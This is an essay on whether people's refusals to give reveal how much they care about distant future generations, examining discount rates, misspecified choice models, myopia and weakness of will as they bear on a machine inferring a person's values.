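Another commenter argued that uncertainty about the risk restores Hanson's conclusion. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that Gwern's rate is right and a 0.1% chance that a very stable legal order will bring the risk down to 0.01% a year. The overall chance of survival is then about 3 in 10,000, almost all of it from the stable scenario, and the expected return is about 5 × 10^99. On this reading, Hanson's factor of 1 in 1,000 already represents the chance that such an order comes about. The commenter cited a similar argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that when we don't know the right time discount rate, we should average the values that the possible rates give to a distant benefit. Over long periods, the lowest rate dominates that average.

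Gwern objected that this sets up a Pascalian wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs every ordinary consideration. A 0.1% chance of stable institutions isn't absurdly small, so the objection is only partly convincing. There are also good reasons to doubt that the prize would be enormous. Several commenters doubted that economic output could keep growing for so long, since growth that looks exponential usually levels off. One added that a fund that keeps pace with the economy always owns the same share of it. A thousand dollars is about a hundred-billionth of an $80 trillion world economy, and it would still be the same fraction after 12,000 years of growing at the same rate as the economy. By then the recipients would probably be so rich that the money would do them little good.

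### What a refusal to invest reveals

The people in this debate disagreed about the expected effect of a dollar by more than 200 orders of magnitude. If Hanson's figures are right, someone who declines to invest must care almost nothing about the distant future. If Gwern's are right, she could care about a future dollar as much as her own and still decline, because she would expect to give the future nothing. Both estimates fit the same behaviour, so we can't infer how much she cares from her refusal alone.

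*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* describes its author's plan to set aside money and time for people 12,000 years from now unless someone produced a good argument against it. After Gwern's reply, the author conceded the point. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the author had come to care less about those people. An observer who assumed Hanson's figures and saw only that the author didn't invest would have inferred indifference, even though the author had been about to invest a few days before.

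Most people have never considered such an investment. One commenter complained that Hanson assumes everyone knows an argument that is mostly his own, and then draws conclusions from their failure to act on it. The same commenter became slightly more interested in investing after reading Hanson, but suspected that money spent today would do more for the future. Children saved by a charity grow up and work, and their contribution to the economy can compound too. Others thought reducing the risk of human extinction was better, since extinction would leave nobody to receive the money. Someone who cared a lot about the future might reject the investment for either reason.

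Hanson's defenders could answer that these are excuses. If the woman really cared, she would look for a better way to help once she had rejected the trust, and she seems not to have looked. This argument is stronger than the one about compound interest because it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of x. But it still depends on what she expected to find. If she assumes that nobody can predictably affect the distant future, searching for a way would also seem pointless to her.

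The multiplier hole largely avoids the problem, because we can see the people on the other side and know that our gifts arrive. Hanson then reintroduces the doubts one at a time. In one version, the hole works only once in a thousand throws but delivers a thousand times as much when it does. In another, we have good theoretical reasons to believe the people exist but can't see them. If someone threw coins to people she could see and stopped when she couldn't, her earlier refusals to help the future might come from the same reluctance to act on theory. If she threw nothing in any version, we would have much better evidence that she didn't care.

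### Saving, birth rates and nuclear waste

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when it would be best to launch an AI far more capable than any human, a choice that people actually face. He took a person-affecting stance, counting only the effects on people who already exist, and found that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A critic in the online discussion of the paper objected that existing people care about humanity's future too, so an analysis of their interests shouldn't leave it out. Bostrom says in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations.

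The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that people seemed to lack strong concern for the long-term future by almost every measure he could think of. He cited research on saving and time discounting, survey answers about extinction, and falling birth rates across the world. He also argued that political debate is nearly always about the living, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate because people want cheap fossil fuels. Few moral philosophers, he added, believe the distant future should take priority. He accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but thought it would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in their own lives and their families.

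The critic argued that governments put enormous weight on people not yet conceived. They regulate for the climate decades from now and plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. The critic thought policy is short-sighted mainly because officials can't predict the future, and that they may even give the future too much weight given how badly they predict it. The critic also expected almost any elected politician to be horrified by a future in which everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

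Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population. They also leave debts to later generations, so their net contribution to the future might be negative. In his view, governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When the woman saves for her retirement, she moves money between two periods of her own life, which is little evidence of how much she cares about strangers. Birth rates depend on contraception, housing and the cost of raising a child. If they measured concern for the distant future, people in 1850 must have cared about it far more than people do now. The emissions from one driver's car have almost no effect on the climate, so x is close to zero for leaving it at home, and even someone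 with a large w may drive.

The evidence on the other side has similar problems. Secure storage of nuclear waste also protects people who live near the site today, and the officials who approve it spend other people's money. Bostrom's comparison of budgets is more informative, because spending on amenities competes directly with spending on the future. But it measures only relative spending, and a government that saw few useful ways to help the distant future would spend little on it whatever its citizens wanted.

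The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Barnett concedes that people care somewhat about future generations, and the critic did not claim that they care as much as they do about the living. If concern rises in proportion to the number of people affected, a weight that hardly shows in everyday spending can dominate a decision about the whole future, as with the woman's 0.4 units. Barnett therefore needs a further premise, such as that concern levels off as the numbers grow, and the choices he cites don't test it. The critic's infertility example does involve the whole future, but it concerns what politicians would say, and nobody has had to pay to prevent such infertility.

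### Time discount rates from markets

Governments have to decide how much to spend now to prevent harm later, and economists disagree about whether to base that decision on people's behaviour. The best-known dispute is between Nicholas Stern, who published a review of the economics of climate change in 2006, and William Nordhaus, who criticised it. According to *Caring about the distant future and past social discount rates* (2023), Stern argued for a time discount rate of 1.4% a year and Nordhaus for about 4.5%. At Stern's rate, it is worth paying up to 25 cents today to prevent a dollar of harm in a hundred years, compared with 1.2 cents at Nordhaus's. For harm two hundred years away, the amounts differ by a factor of about 400.

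Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with the returns that people accept in markets. *Link moral interlude from the wizard and the prophet* describes the reasoning of economists who take this view: people care most about the next few years, and policy should respect that. Weitzman complained of intellectuals "imposing their own value judgments on the rest of the world". Applied to a whole society, the case for the discount is that if citizens show by their saving and borrowing that they value the future less, a government that acts for them should too.

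But markets don't provide a single rate. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, points out that interest on high-grade bonds has averaged about 1% or 2%, while returns on shares have been much higher. He thinks the bond rate is the obvious one to use. At 1.5%, preventing a dollar of harm a century from now is worth about 23 cents today, close to Stern's answer. An economist who accepts that behaviour should determine the discount rate could therefore agree or disagree with Stern, depending on which behaviour she observes.

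Even a single market rate wouldn't tell us how much people care about the future for its own sake. Economists usually break the time discount rate r into two parts:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which people value well-being less simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern's 1.4% comes almost entirely from ηg, with δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%. Suppose we observe a market rate of 4.5% and growth of 1.5%. A person with δ at 1.5% and η at 2 would fit that rate, and so would a person with δ at zero and η at 3. The second person gives full weight to later people's well-being and saves little only because she expects them to be rich.

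A discount rate inferred from people's behaviour in one setting can also be absurd in another. Someone who has decided to swim may hesitate at the edge of the cold water. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that a constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this, and nobody would apply such a rate to a pension. The same problem arises over very long periods. At 4.5% a year, a benefit in a thousand years is worth about 80 times as much as the same benefit a century later, but it is hard to believe that anyone cares that much more about the people who live earlier.

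A 2023 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* makes a different objection, that such choices reveal social distance rather than time preference. We care more about ourselves, our families and people we know than about strangers, and everyone in the far future is a stranger. If social distance explains the woman's behaviour, her concern should fall steeply over the first few generations and then hardly fall at all, since someone born in 3,000 years is about as much a stranger to her as someone born in 300.

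Suppose she counts a stranger's well-being at 1% of her own. If distance in time made no further difference, a stranger in a thousand years would also count for 1%. If she also discounted at 4.5% a year, that stranger would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of 1%. We can't tell these two cases apart from her bank balance, but we might be able to from her gifts. If she gave as little to strangers alive today as to future ones, per unit of good she expected to do, we would have no reason to think time itself mattered to her. Bostrom observed in the online debate that governments also do relatively little for living people in other countries, which fits this explanation.

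This objection doesn't show that future people matter to her as much as she says they do. A stranger who counts for 1% as much as oneself still has a low weight, and proponents of the discount could accept that. But they would have to give up the idea that her concern shrinks exponentially with time. With enough future strangers, even 1% for each could again outweigh everything else in her life.

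### Protection against extreme hypotheses

The discount also has a practical justification. A machine that averages across value hypotheses can let the one with the highest stakes determine its choices, and those stakes can be very large. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* estimates that up to 10^52 lives could be lost to extinction, and argues that a consequentialist can't avoid the implications of a number that large. Barnett rejects any moral view that treats the billions now alive as negligible beside 10^23 potential people. If the machine gave such a view even a one-in-a-billion probability, it might sacrifice everything the woman has to slightly improve the odds of a large future. Under the pure softmax rule, her refusals prevent this because they lower the hypothesis's probability faster than its stakes rise.

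Hanson's remark about representing a group supports the same policy. An adviser would be abusing a client's trust if he spent her savings on people in the year 14,000, assuming that she must care about them deep down. A machine that defers to what she does at least has her own decisions as its authority.

The protection has a serious gap, however, because the discount fails when a machine acting for her can do things that she never could. A hypothesis about her values loses credibility only through choices she should have made differently if it were true. Consider the hypothesis that she cares enormously about what happens in other galaxies after the Sun has burned out. She has never believed that she could affect this, so none of her choices count against the hypothesis. It does no harm while she makes all the decisions. But if a powerful machine acting for her could affect those galaxies,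 the hypothesis would matter a great deal to the machine's decisions, and it would have lost none of its prior credibility.

It can also lead the machine to take risks that she would find appalling. Suppose it concludes from her record that she has no concern for future people. Someone then offers it a plan that would make her a hundred dollars richer but carries a one-in-a-million chance that humanity dies out a year after her death. The machine accepts, because its estimate of her values gives no weight to people living after she dies. But her refusals to give twenty dollars to an uncertain project are poor evidence that she would accept this plan.

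A machine could avoid both problems by directly limiting how much any one hypothesis can influence a decision, whatever its stakes. It could then leave open whether the woman cares about future generations, instead of having to conclude that she doesn't. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and they couldn't infer it from her shopping.

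## The view that the discount is a modelling error

On another view, the woman may care a great deal about future generations, and the machine misses this because of how it interprets her refusals. Its formula treats each refusal either as evidence that the gift was worth less to her than the money or as a random mistake. If people also refuse for other reasons, the model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how people really choose. Much of the penalty against the high-stakes hypothesis would then result from the formula and be weak evidence about what she values.

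In his argument about long-term investment, Hanson reasons as some economists often do, that if people say they want something but don't use an easy way to get it, they must not really want it. The same reasoning suggests that employers don't want intelligent staff, because they could give applicants an IQ test and usually don't. One critic replied in an online essay that this treats inefficiency as evidence of indifference. An IQ test would be slightly awkward and carries unknown risks, and most employers don't use one. The critic thinks these reasons are enough to stop people from doing something even when it would get them what they care about a lot.

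A commenter objected that the length of time matters. We learn little if an employer doesn't test applicants this year, but IQ tests have existed for a century, and over such a long period people tend to find efficient ways to get what they want. The critic agreed that behaviour over a century would be much stronger evidence, provided the method was well known, easy to copy, reasonably priced and clearly effective. Sending money to people thousands of years from now doesn't meet those conditions, since nobody has seen it work.

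How much a long period of inaction tells us about someone's values also depends on how often people reconsider. If the woman had a 10% chance each year of thinking seriously about helping future people, there would be a 1.5% chance that she went forty years without thinking seriously about it. If she had a 1% chance each year, that figure would be 67%, and forty years of inaction would be unsurprising even if she cared a lot.

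Another commenter suggested that choices show what motivates people, which can differ from what they care about. The difference matters when a machine makes decisions for her rather than only predicting her shopping, because it may be able to act on concerns that never moved her to act.

### Doubting that a gift would work

So far, x has been the number of future lives the woman expects a gift to add. We can split this into two parts, letting x stand for the effect of a gift that works and p for her credence, the probability she gives to its working. The formula becomes

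$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5 - p\,wx)}$$

From her record of ten gifts in 1,000 chances, the machine can now infer only that p·wx is about 0.4. If she is sure that gifts work, a gift is worth 0.4 units to her, as before. But her record would be just as likely if she thought a gift had a one in a thousand chance of working and valued one that worked at 400 units, or 80 times its cost.

The high-stakes hypothesis that a gift is worth 50 units therefore fits her behaviour perfectly if p is 0.8%. If the machine assigns a prior probability of 10% to her being this doubtful, the hypothesis loses at most a factor of ten relative to the best fit, whereas before that factor had more than 19,000 digits.

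The machine might also have better information than she does about which projects work. If it found one certain to succeed, it should value the gift at 50 units on this hypothesis, even though she would have valued it at 0.4. Her doubt was a belief about charities, and the machine has no reason to copy it when its own information is better.

But her doubt has to grow in proportion to the stakes. If a successful gift were worth 50 million units to her, she would refuse it 99% of the time only if she put its chance of success at about 8 in a billion. People who say "that probably wouldn't work" rarely mean anything so extreme. Ordinary scepticism can explain her behaviour if the future matters to her a hundred times more than that behaviour suggests, but it does little to explain it if the future matters a billion times more.

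She could also expect a gift to do no good on balance without holding any extreme belief. If she thinks an act is equally likely to help or harm people a thousand years from now, and by equal amounts, its expected effect on them is zero however much she cares about them. Many people may be in roughly this position about the distant future. This view is less natural for efforts to prevent human extinction in the next few decades, where the direction of the effect seems clearer.

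### Gifts she never considered

The original example supposed that she knew about all 1,000 chances to give. Suppose instead that she considers a gift on only a fraction q of those occasions, and otherwise keeps her money without thinking about it. If she has no doubts about whether gifts work,

$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{q}{1 + \exp(5 - wx)}$$

The table compares this with the effect of doubt. Each row shows how much she would have to value a successful gift for the formula to predict ten gifts in 1,000 chances.

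| Value of p or q | Worth of a gift if p is her credence that it works | Worth of a gift if q is the chance that she considers it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 20 | 5 |
| 1% | 40 | No upper limit |

In the last row, she thought of giving ten times and gave each time. Her record would be the same whether a gift was worth 50 units or 50 million, because a gift's value can't make her give when she isn't thinking about it. So inattention can explain her record however high the stakes are, whereas doubt has to become more extreme as the stakes rise.

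Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when an observer is wrong about which options someone considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

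Freedman and colleagues tested the problem with simulated people who had to cross grids containing patches of lava. Each person chose the best route from the ones she considered, and a robot inferred her preferences using a different list of routes. They then measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. When the list contained all of her routes plus a better one she had missed, the robot lost 0.23 on average. When the list contained a better route but left out some she had considered, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The median loss was zero in both cases, so the averages reflect a minority of very bad errors.

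In the worst of these cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose the woman compares two flights and takes the one that pollutes less. The robot's model omits the dirtier flight and includes a train she never considered, so she appears to have picked the more polluting of two options. The robot then treats a choice she made partly for the climate as evidence that she doesn't care about it.

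In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although she would have done better to avoid the lava and never reach the goal. The robot assumed she had rejected that option, so its conclusions about her preferences were badly wrong. The woman's case is similar if she thinks of charity as something that helps people alive today.

Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list of options too long rather than too short, because extra options did no harm on average when the person had considered the best one. That advice could backfire here, because the machine would count every listed project she has never heard of as one she had refused. The experiments used randomly generated lists and people who always chose the best option they considered, so they show that these errors can be serious but not how common they are.

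### Projects that need other people

The woman may believe a project would work if enough people joined, but expect that too few will. Suppose twenty landowners could protect a river valley for people who will live there centuries from now, but only if all twenty contribute. Each landowner values success at 50 units, and a contribution costs 5.

If each landowner expects any other to contribute with a probability of 99%, the chance that all nineteen others do is 83%. A contribution is then worth about 41 units, so practically everyone contributes. If each expects any other to contribute with a probability of 1%, the chance falls to one in 10^38. A contribution is then worth practically nothing, so landowners contribute only by occasional mistake. Their values are the same in both cases, and their expectations largely produce the behaviour they expect.

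A commenter on the critic's essay raised this kind of situation as a problem for revealed preferences, since an observer might conclude that people prefer the outcome they are stuck with. Another replied that the method, properly applied, doesn't imply this. No single landowner can choose between a protected valley and an unprotected one, so a refusal doesn't show which of the two she prefers. We would have to work out her values from choices she does control, then calculate which outcome those values favour.

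So the machine should multiply wx by the chance that her contribution makes the difference. The correction is large for treaties and for projects that fail without enough support, but small for gifts that do some good on their own, such as paying for another week of a researcher's time. Many of her 1,000 refusals may have involved gifts of that kind.

### A future that seems safe

We rarely protect things we don't think are in danger. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that this hides how much the future matters to us. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after we die. Most of us take it for granted that humanity will survive us for a while, so we don't notice how much we depend on its survival.

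Scheffler asks us to imagine knowing that we will live long lives and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days later. He and most people he has discussed it with find the idea profoundly disturbing. A cancer researcher or an engineer who makes bridges safer might see little point in continuing their work. Concern for the friends and family who would die could explain this reaction, so he adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone becomes infertile, and humanity slowly dies out, but no one's life is cut short. Scheffler expects that this too would cause widespread despair, although the only people missing would be strangers who were never born.

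If he is right, the machine has made a mistake about x. Suppose the woman values humanity's survival at a million units, and a gift would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of extinction. If she thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, the gift is worth 10 units to her and she gives 99% of the time. If she thinks it is 0.1%, the gift is worth 0.1 units and she refuses 99% of the time. She would then be refusing because she thinks extinction is unlikely, and the machine would be wrong to infer that she is indifferent to humanity's survival.

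In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from things we already value and want to preserve. In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves identifies four kinds of reason: the value of many of our activities depends on people continuing to exist, many of us love humanity, we value things such as singing and friendship that would disappear with it, and we and later generations depend on each other. Greaves objects that the appeals to love and valuation describe how we care about the future without explaining why we should. That objection is reasonable against a moral theory, but it matters less for the machine, whose task is to find out what the woman does value.

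The kind of concern Scheffler describes need not grow with the number of future people. Someone who wants her work to have a point, or who loves humanity as a whole, might be devastated by human extinction but care little whether a trillion people or a quadrillion live after her. The machine could then scale up her concern with the change in the probability of extinction, but not with the number of lives.

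Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, rejects Scheffler's further claim that the survival of future people matters more to us than our own. In the infertility story, the present generation will die and nobody will replace it, so our horror could be a response to both facts together. Hiller compares this with a traveller who crosses a desert with apples and oranges and no water. Losing the apples is a minor problem, and losing the oranges after that is fatal, but that doesn't mean the oranges were worth more. If the traveller had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed essential.

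This seems right, but the modelling-error view doesn't depend on the comparison. It depends only on the end of humanity being terrible for the woman in her actual situation, in which she will die whatever happens. Hiller anticipates this reply and answers that we might care much less about future people if we could live indefinitely ourselves, which would show that the concern isn't deep. But a person can value something deeply because of a permanent fact about her life, and the machine has to act for a woman who is mortal.

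Hiller's doubts about the story are more damaging. In the novel, the collapse happens partly because people hoard goods for an old age with no younger generation to look after them, which is a selfish reason to fear infertility. People who have built their lives around one expectation may also despair when it fails, even if they would have lived happily without it. He adds that our reckless treatment of the climate suggests we don't value future people much, since he suspects we would be more careful if we expected to suffer most of the harm ourselves. Climate change is a widely known threat, so the people who ignore it can't all be taking the future for granted.

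### Patient people who forecast badly

In the models above, the woman holds a single clear belief about what a gift would do. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that someone whose forecasts are noisy can look impatient even if she values later benefits as much as earlier ones.

The person has to estimate the value u of an event t years away. She imagines it and gets a signal s, which is correct on average but contains random error. The error tends to be larger for more distant events. She also has a general expectation about events of this kind, with mean μ and variance σ_u². A sensible forecaster doesn't fully trust a noisy signal, so she adjusts it towards her general expectation:

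$$E[u \mid s] = \mu + D(t)\,(s - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_t^2/\sigma_u^2}$$

Here σ_t² is the variance of the error. If μ is zero, her estimate is on average D(t) times the true value. Since D falls as t rises, she behaves as though she discounted later benefits. If the variance rises in proportion to time, D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), the hyperbolic curve psychologists often use to describe impatience.

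Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4 units and swerving a loss of 2, so she ought to swerve. But most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and she can't see this one clearly. With a signal variance of 9 and a prior variance of 1, her average estimate of the payoff from hitting it is −1 + (1/10)(−4 + 1) = −1.3. That is a smaller loss than swerving, so she drives on and hits it. It would be a mistake to infer that she cares less about damage to her car when it is a few seconds away.

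They then imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows what every reward is worth and fits a noisy-choice model to this person's decisions. He assumes that she discounts the future and tries to estimate how steeply. They prove that his estimate of her discount function will be D(t), normalised to equal 1 for immediate rewards, although she doesn't discount at all. His model also predicts the probabilities of her choices exactly, so he can't tell from the fit that he has misunderstood her.

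We can extend this to the distant future, although Gabaix and Laibson wrote about rewards to the person who chooses. If α is 0.1 a year, a benefit in 1,000 years has a D of about 1%. A gift truly worth 50 units would then seem worth half a unit on average, and the woman would usually refuse it. A constant time discount rate of 4.5% would reduce its apparent value to practically nothing. So noise that grows steadily over time can hide a large concern for the future, but probably not an astronomical one. Poor foresight would instead make her overestimate the gift if she expected most gifts of this kind to do more good than this one.

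The theory predicts that people will become more patient when they have experience with a type of decision, more time to think, or help imagining the consequences. We wouldn't expect this if their impatience were a real preference for earlier benefits. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence for each prediction. In one set of studies, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when researchers presented a similar choice as foraging. In another study, researchers taught older workers about the benefits of claiming their pensions later, and the share working a year later rose by four percentage points. These results suggest that some apparent impatience is poor forecasting. But they involve rewards that people or animals would soon receive themselves, so they don't show how much of the woman's apparent indifference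 to strangers has the same cause.

### Conditions under which choices mislead

Economists have also tried to say in general when we should distrust revealed preferences. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, identify five warning signs that someone's choices may differ from her true interests:

- she accepts a default instead of making an active choice
- the decision is complex
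- she has little personal experience of it
- other people are marketing to her
- the costs and benefits come at different times

Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were members. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, the sign-up figures imply that membership was worth between 0.3 and 1.1 units less to the average employee than staying out, while the automatic enrolment figures imply that it was worth between 1.8 and 3.2 units more. Changing the enrolment procedure can't have changed the plan's value to employees that much, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

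Four of the five conditions clearly apply to decisions about distant future people. Keeping the money is the default, so the woman can refuse without deciding anything. The consequences are harder to forecast than those of a pension, which Beshears and colleagues consider too complex for most people to judge well. The benefits come long after the costs. She also gets no feedback, because she will never learn whether her gift reached anyone in the year 4000. By contrast, new credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, because people learn from each fee to avoid the next. The fifth condition, marketing, is harder to assess, since companies advertise things she could buy for herself, but charities advertise too.

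These conditions are reasons to trust her choices less, but they don't show that she cares more than her choices suggest. A complicated appeal or a moving advertisement could lead her to give too much. The default is the exception, because it pushes her towards keeping the money.

Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways to find out what people want when their choices are unreliable, but some of them work poorly here. One is to give more weight to what people choose after long experience, but nobody has experience of helping people in the distant future. Another is to average over many people so that their errors cancel out, which fails if the same default affects everyone. They also recommend modelling people's mistakes explicitly, and warn that a wrong model may give wrong results.

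### What a wrong model costs the learner

We can't check an inference about real people's values against the truth, so it is hard to measure how much damage a wrong model does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this problem by simulating people whose values they had set. They began with a perfectly rational planner and changed one part of its calculations at a time, which produced optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness and other biases. They then compared a learner that knew the planner's bias with one that assumed noisy rationality.

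In one example that closely resembles the discount, a planner on a small grid can walk to either of two rewards, one nearby and one further away. It searches at most four moves ahead, which is too few to reach the distant reward, so it walks to the nearby one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality predicts that the planner would make the longer trip if the distant reward were much larger. It therefore infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one, even though the planner would have made the same choice whatever the distant reward was worth.

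In their simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, the learner could do better by knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. Even a learner that confused a short planning horizon with a steep discount rate did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner understands the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way however much it valued speed. One that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when it valued speed highly, and its behaviour gave the learner far more information about its preferences.

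But the example with two rewards doesn't have that advantage. A planner that can't see the distant reward walks to the nearby one whatever the distant one is worth, so a learner with the correct model can only keep its prior about the distant reward. If the woman's neglect of the future is like this, correcting the machine's model would remove its confidence that she doesn't care but wouldn't provide evidence that she does.

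### Whether these allowances could excuse any value

The main objection to the modelling-error view is that, with enough such allowances, we could attribute any value to anyone. Suppose someone proposes that the woman would give everything she owns to have pebbles arranged in neat piles on the Moon. She has never done anything about it, but she has no way of getting there, and the idea has probably never occurred to her. Her choices fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the one about future generations. Formal proofs show that choices alone can't rule out such combinations of values and biases.

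One reply is that allowances count against a hypothesis when the machine doesn't know their values in advance. Suppose that before seeing her record, the machine treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On the high-stakes hypothesis, she gives whenever she considers it, so any number of gifts from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and the chance of exactly ten is 1 in 1,001. The best fit, with a gift worth 0.4 units, gives a 13% chance of exactly ten. The record therefore favours the best fit over the high-stakes hypothesis by a factor of about 126, because a hypothesis that could fit almost any record gains little support from fitting this one.

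This penalty is real but too small to answer the objection. Like the penalty when one habit settled all her choices, it stays the same however high the stakes are, so a hypothesis with high enough stakes can still determine what the machine does. Once the machine allows for inattention, it needs some other protection against extreme hypotheses.

A better reply is that the allowances should depend on evidence about the woman, not only on which values we hope to find. We can ask whether she has heard of any project for future generations, and how likely she thinks it is to work. We have no reason to think she secretly loves lunar pebbles, but she says that future people matter to her, and the end of humanity would probably distress her. How much her words should count is a separate question, but they are a reason for the machine to treat the two hypotheses differently before it looks at her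 choices.

Her inattention may itself be evidence of how much she cares, because people tend to think about what they care about. Hiller suggests that we may distract ourselves with phones, work and family partly because we don't endorse our concern for others and would rather not act on it. In Gabaix and Laibson's theory, people also forecast better when the stakes are high, because they have more reason to think carefully. If the future mattered enormously to the woman, we might expect her to consider it more often than a few times in a thousand. The machine could allow for this by making q increase with w. That would restore only part of the discount, because someone who believes that nothing can be done about the future has little reason to keep thinking about it.

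Each allowance also predicts what should change her behaviour. If she doubts that gifts work, good evidence that they do should make her give more. So should a reminder if she forgets about future people, a commitment from others if she expects to act alone, and a credible threat if she feels safe. Suppose she believed that a gift would work, thought about it carefully, knew that others were contributing and saw the danger, but still refused hundreds of times. None of the four allowances would explain those refusals, which would count against the high-stakes hypothesis almost as heavily as they did at first.

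## The view that people are weak-willed about values they hold

Suppose the woman had none of these excuses. She believed a gift would work, had it in mind, and judged that giving was the best use of her twenty dollars, but she kept the money anyway. On a third view of her record, many of the 990 refusals were like this, and she cares about future generations as much as she says but repeatedly fails to act on it. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and usually define it as acting against one's own judgement about what is best to do.

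Samuel Johnson argued in *The Rambler* no. 14 (1750) that it is unjust to accuse a man of hypocrisy because he praises virtues that he neglects to practise. The man may sincerely see the advantages of mastering his passions without having mastered them yet, just as someone can be sure that a journey is worth making but lack the courage to set out. Such people surely exist. But hypocrites also fail to act on the values they profess, so Johnson's defence doesn't help a machine that infers values from behaviour to tell the two apart.

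### How people can act against their own judgement

Hare thought that conduct reveals a person's principles, so he had to explain apparent weakness of will as something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes his two explanations. In some cases the person is unable to do what she thinks she ought to, like Medea in the Greek myth, whom Hare considered helpless against her emotions. In others she uses "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, meaning that most people would say she ought to give, though she doesn't think so herself. The second explanation could easily fit a woman who says what respectable people say about the future.

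People seem able to act against their values without losing control. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert when there was only one for each diner. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't lose control and snatch at the food. He wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Donald Davidson tried to show in 1970 how weakness of will is possible. He began with two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she intentionally does either. The second is that if she judges one thing to be better than another, she wants to do it more. Together they imply that nobody who judges giving money to be better than keeping it, and believes she is free to do either, will intentionally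 keep it.

Davidson's solution was to separate two judgements. The first, "all things considered, giving is better", means that the woman's reasons, taken together, favour giving. The second, "giving is better", is a verdict without that qualification. The encyclopedia compares the first to the view of a detective who thinks all the evidence so far points to one suspect but hasn't yet concluded that the suspect is guilty. The woman can make the first judgement, never reach the second, and keep her money without contradicting herself. She is still irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that people should do what all their available reasons favour.

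Many later philosophers thought this left out the most common cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who has to get up early and has already drunk much of a bottle of wine. Sam says outright that it would be best to stop, so he seems to have reached a verdict, but he keeps drinking. Alfred Mele's simpler explanation is that the strength of a person's desire for something may not match how highly she rates it, for instance because the reward is close at hand. This is the easiest account for the machine to use, since noisy rationality uses a single number for both.

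### What she values and what moves her

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives the fullest statement of the distinction between what people value and what moves them to act. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act, and it only partly overlaps with her values.

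Upbringing, like appetite, can make people act against their values. Watson mentions someone brought up to think divorce wicked, who still shrinks from it after concluding that there is no reason to stay married. Similarly, the woman may have made her ten gifts out of a guilt she learned as a child and doesn't endorse. In that case, the gifts were the lapses and the 990 refusals expressed her judgement. An observer who assumes that the generous acts show her values and the selfish ones her weakness is assuming what he was supposed to infer from her behaviour.

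Watson also argues that the two systems can't be completely separate. If a supposed value never inclined a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that the person didn't hold it.

Two years later Watson questioned the usual distinction between weakness and compulsion, that the weak could have resisted and the compelled could not. He accepted that people knowingly act against their better judgement, but found no justification for claiming that they could have done otherwise. He proposed instead that weak people have failed to develop normal capacities for self-control, whereas compulsive desires would defeat someone who had those capacities.

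Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, draws the distinction differently. Someone who acts compulsively wants only to be rid of an urge. A student who goes to a party when she thinks she should study is merely weak, because on reflection she would give the party some weight for its own sake. The woman is weak too by this test, since she would presumably agree that the things she buys are worth having. This matters because the machine priced a gift at 5 units by observing her other purchases. If she bought things compulsively, that figure might reflect the strength of her urges more than what the money was worth to her.

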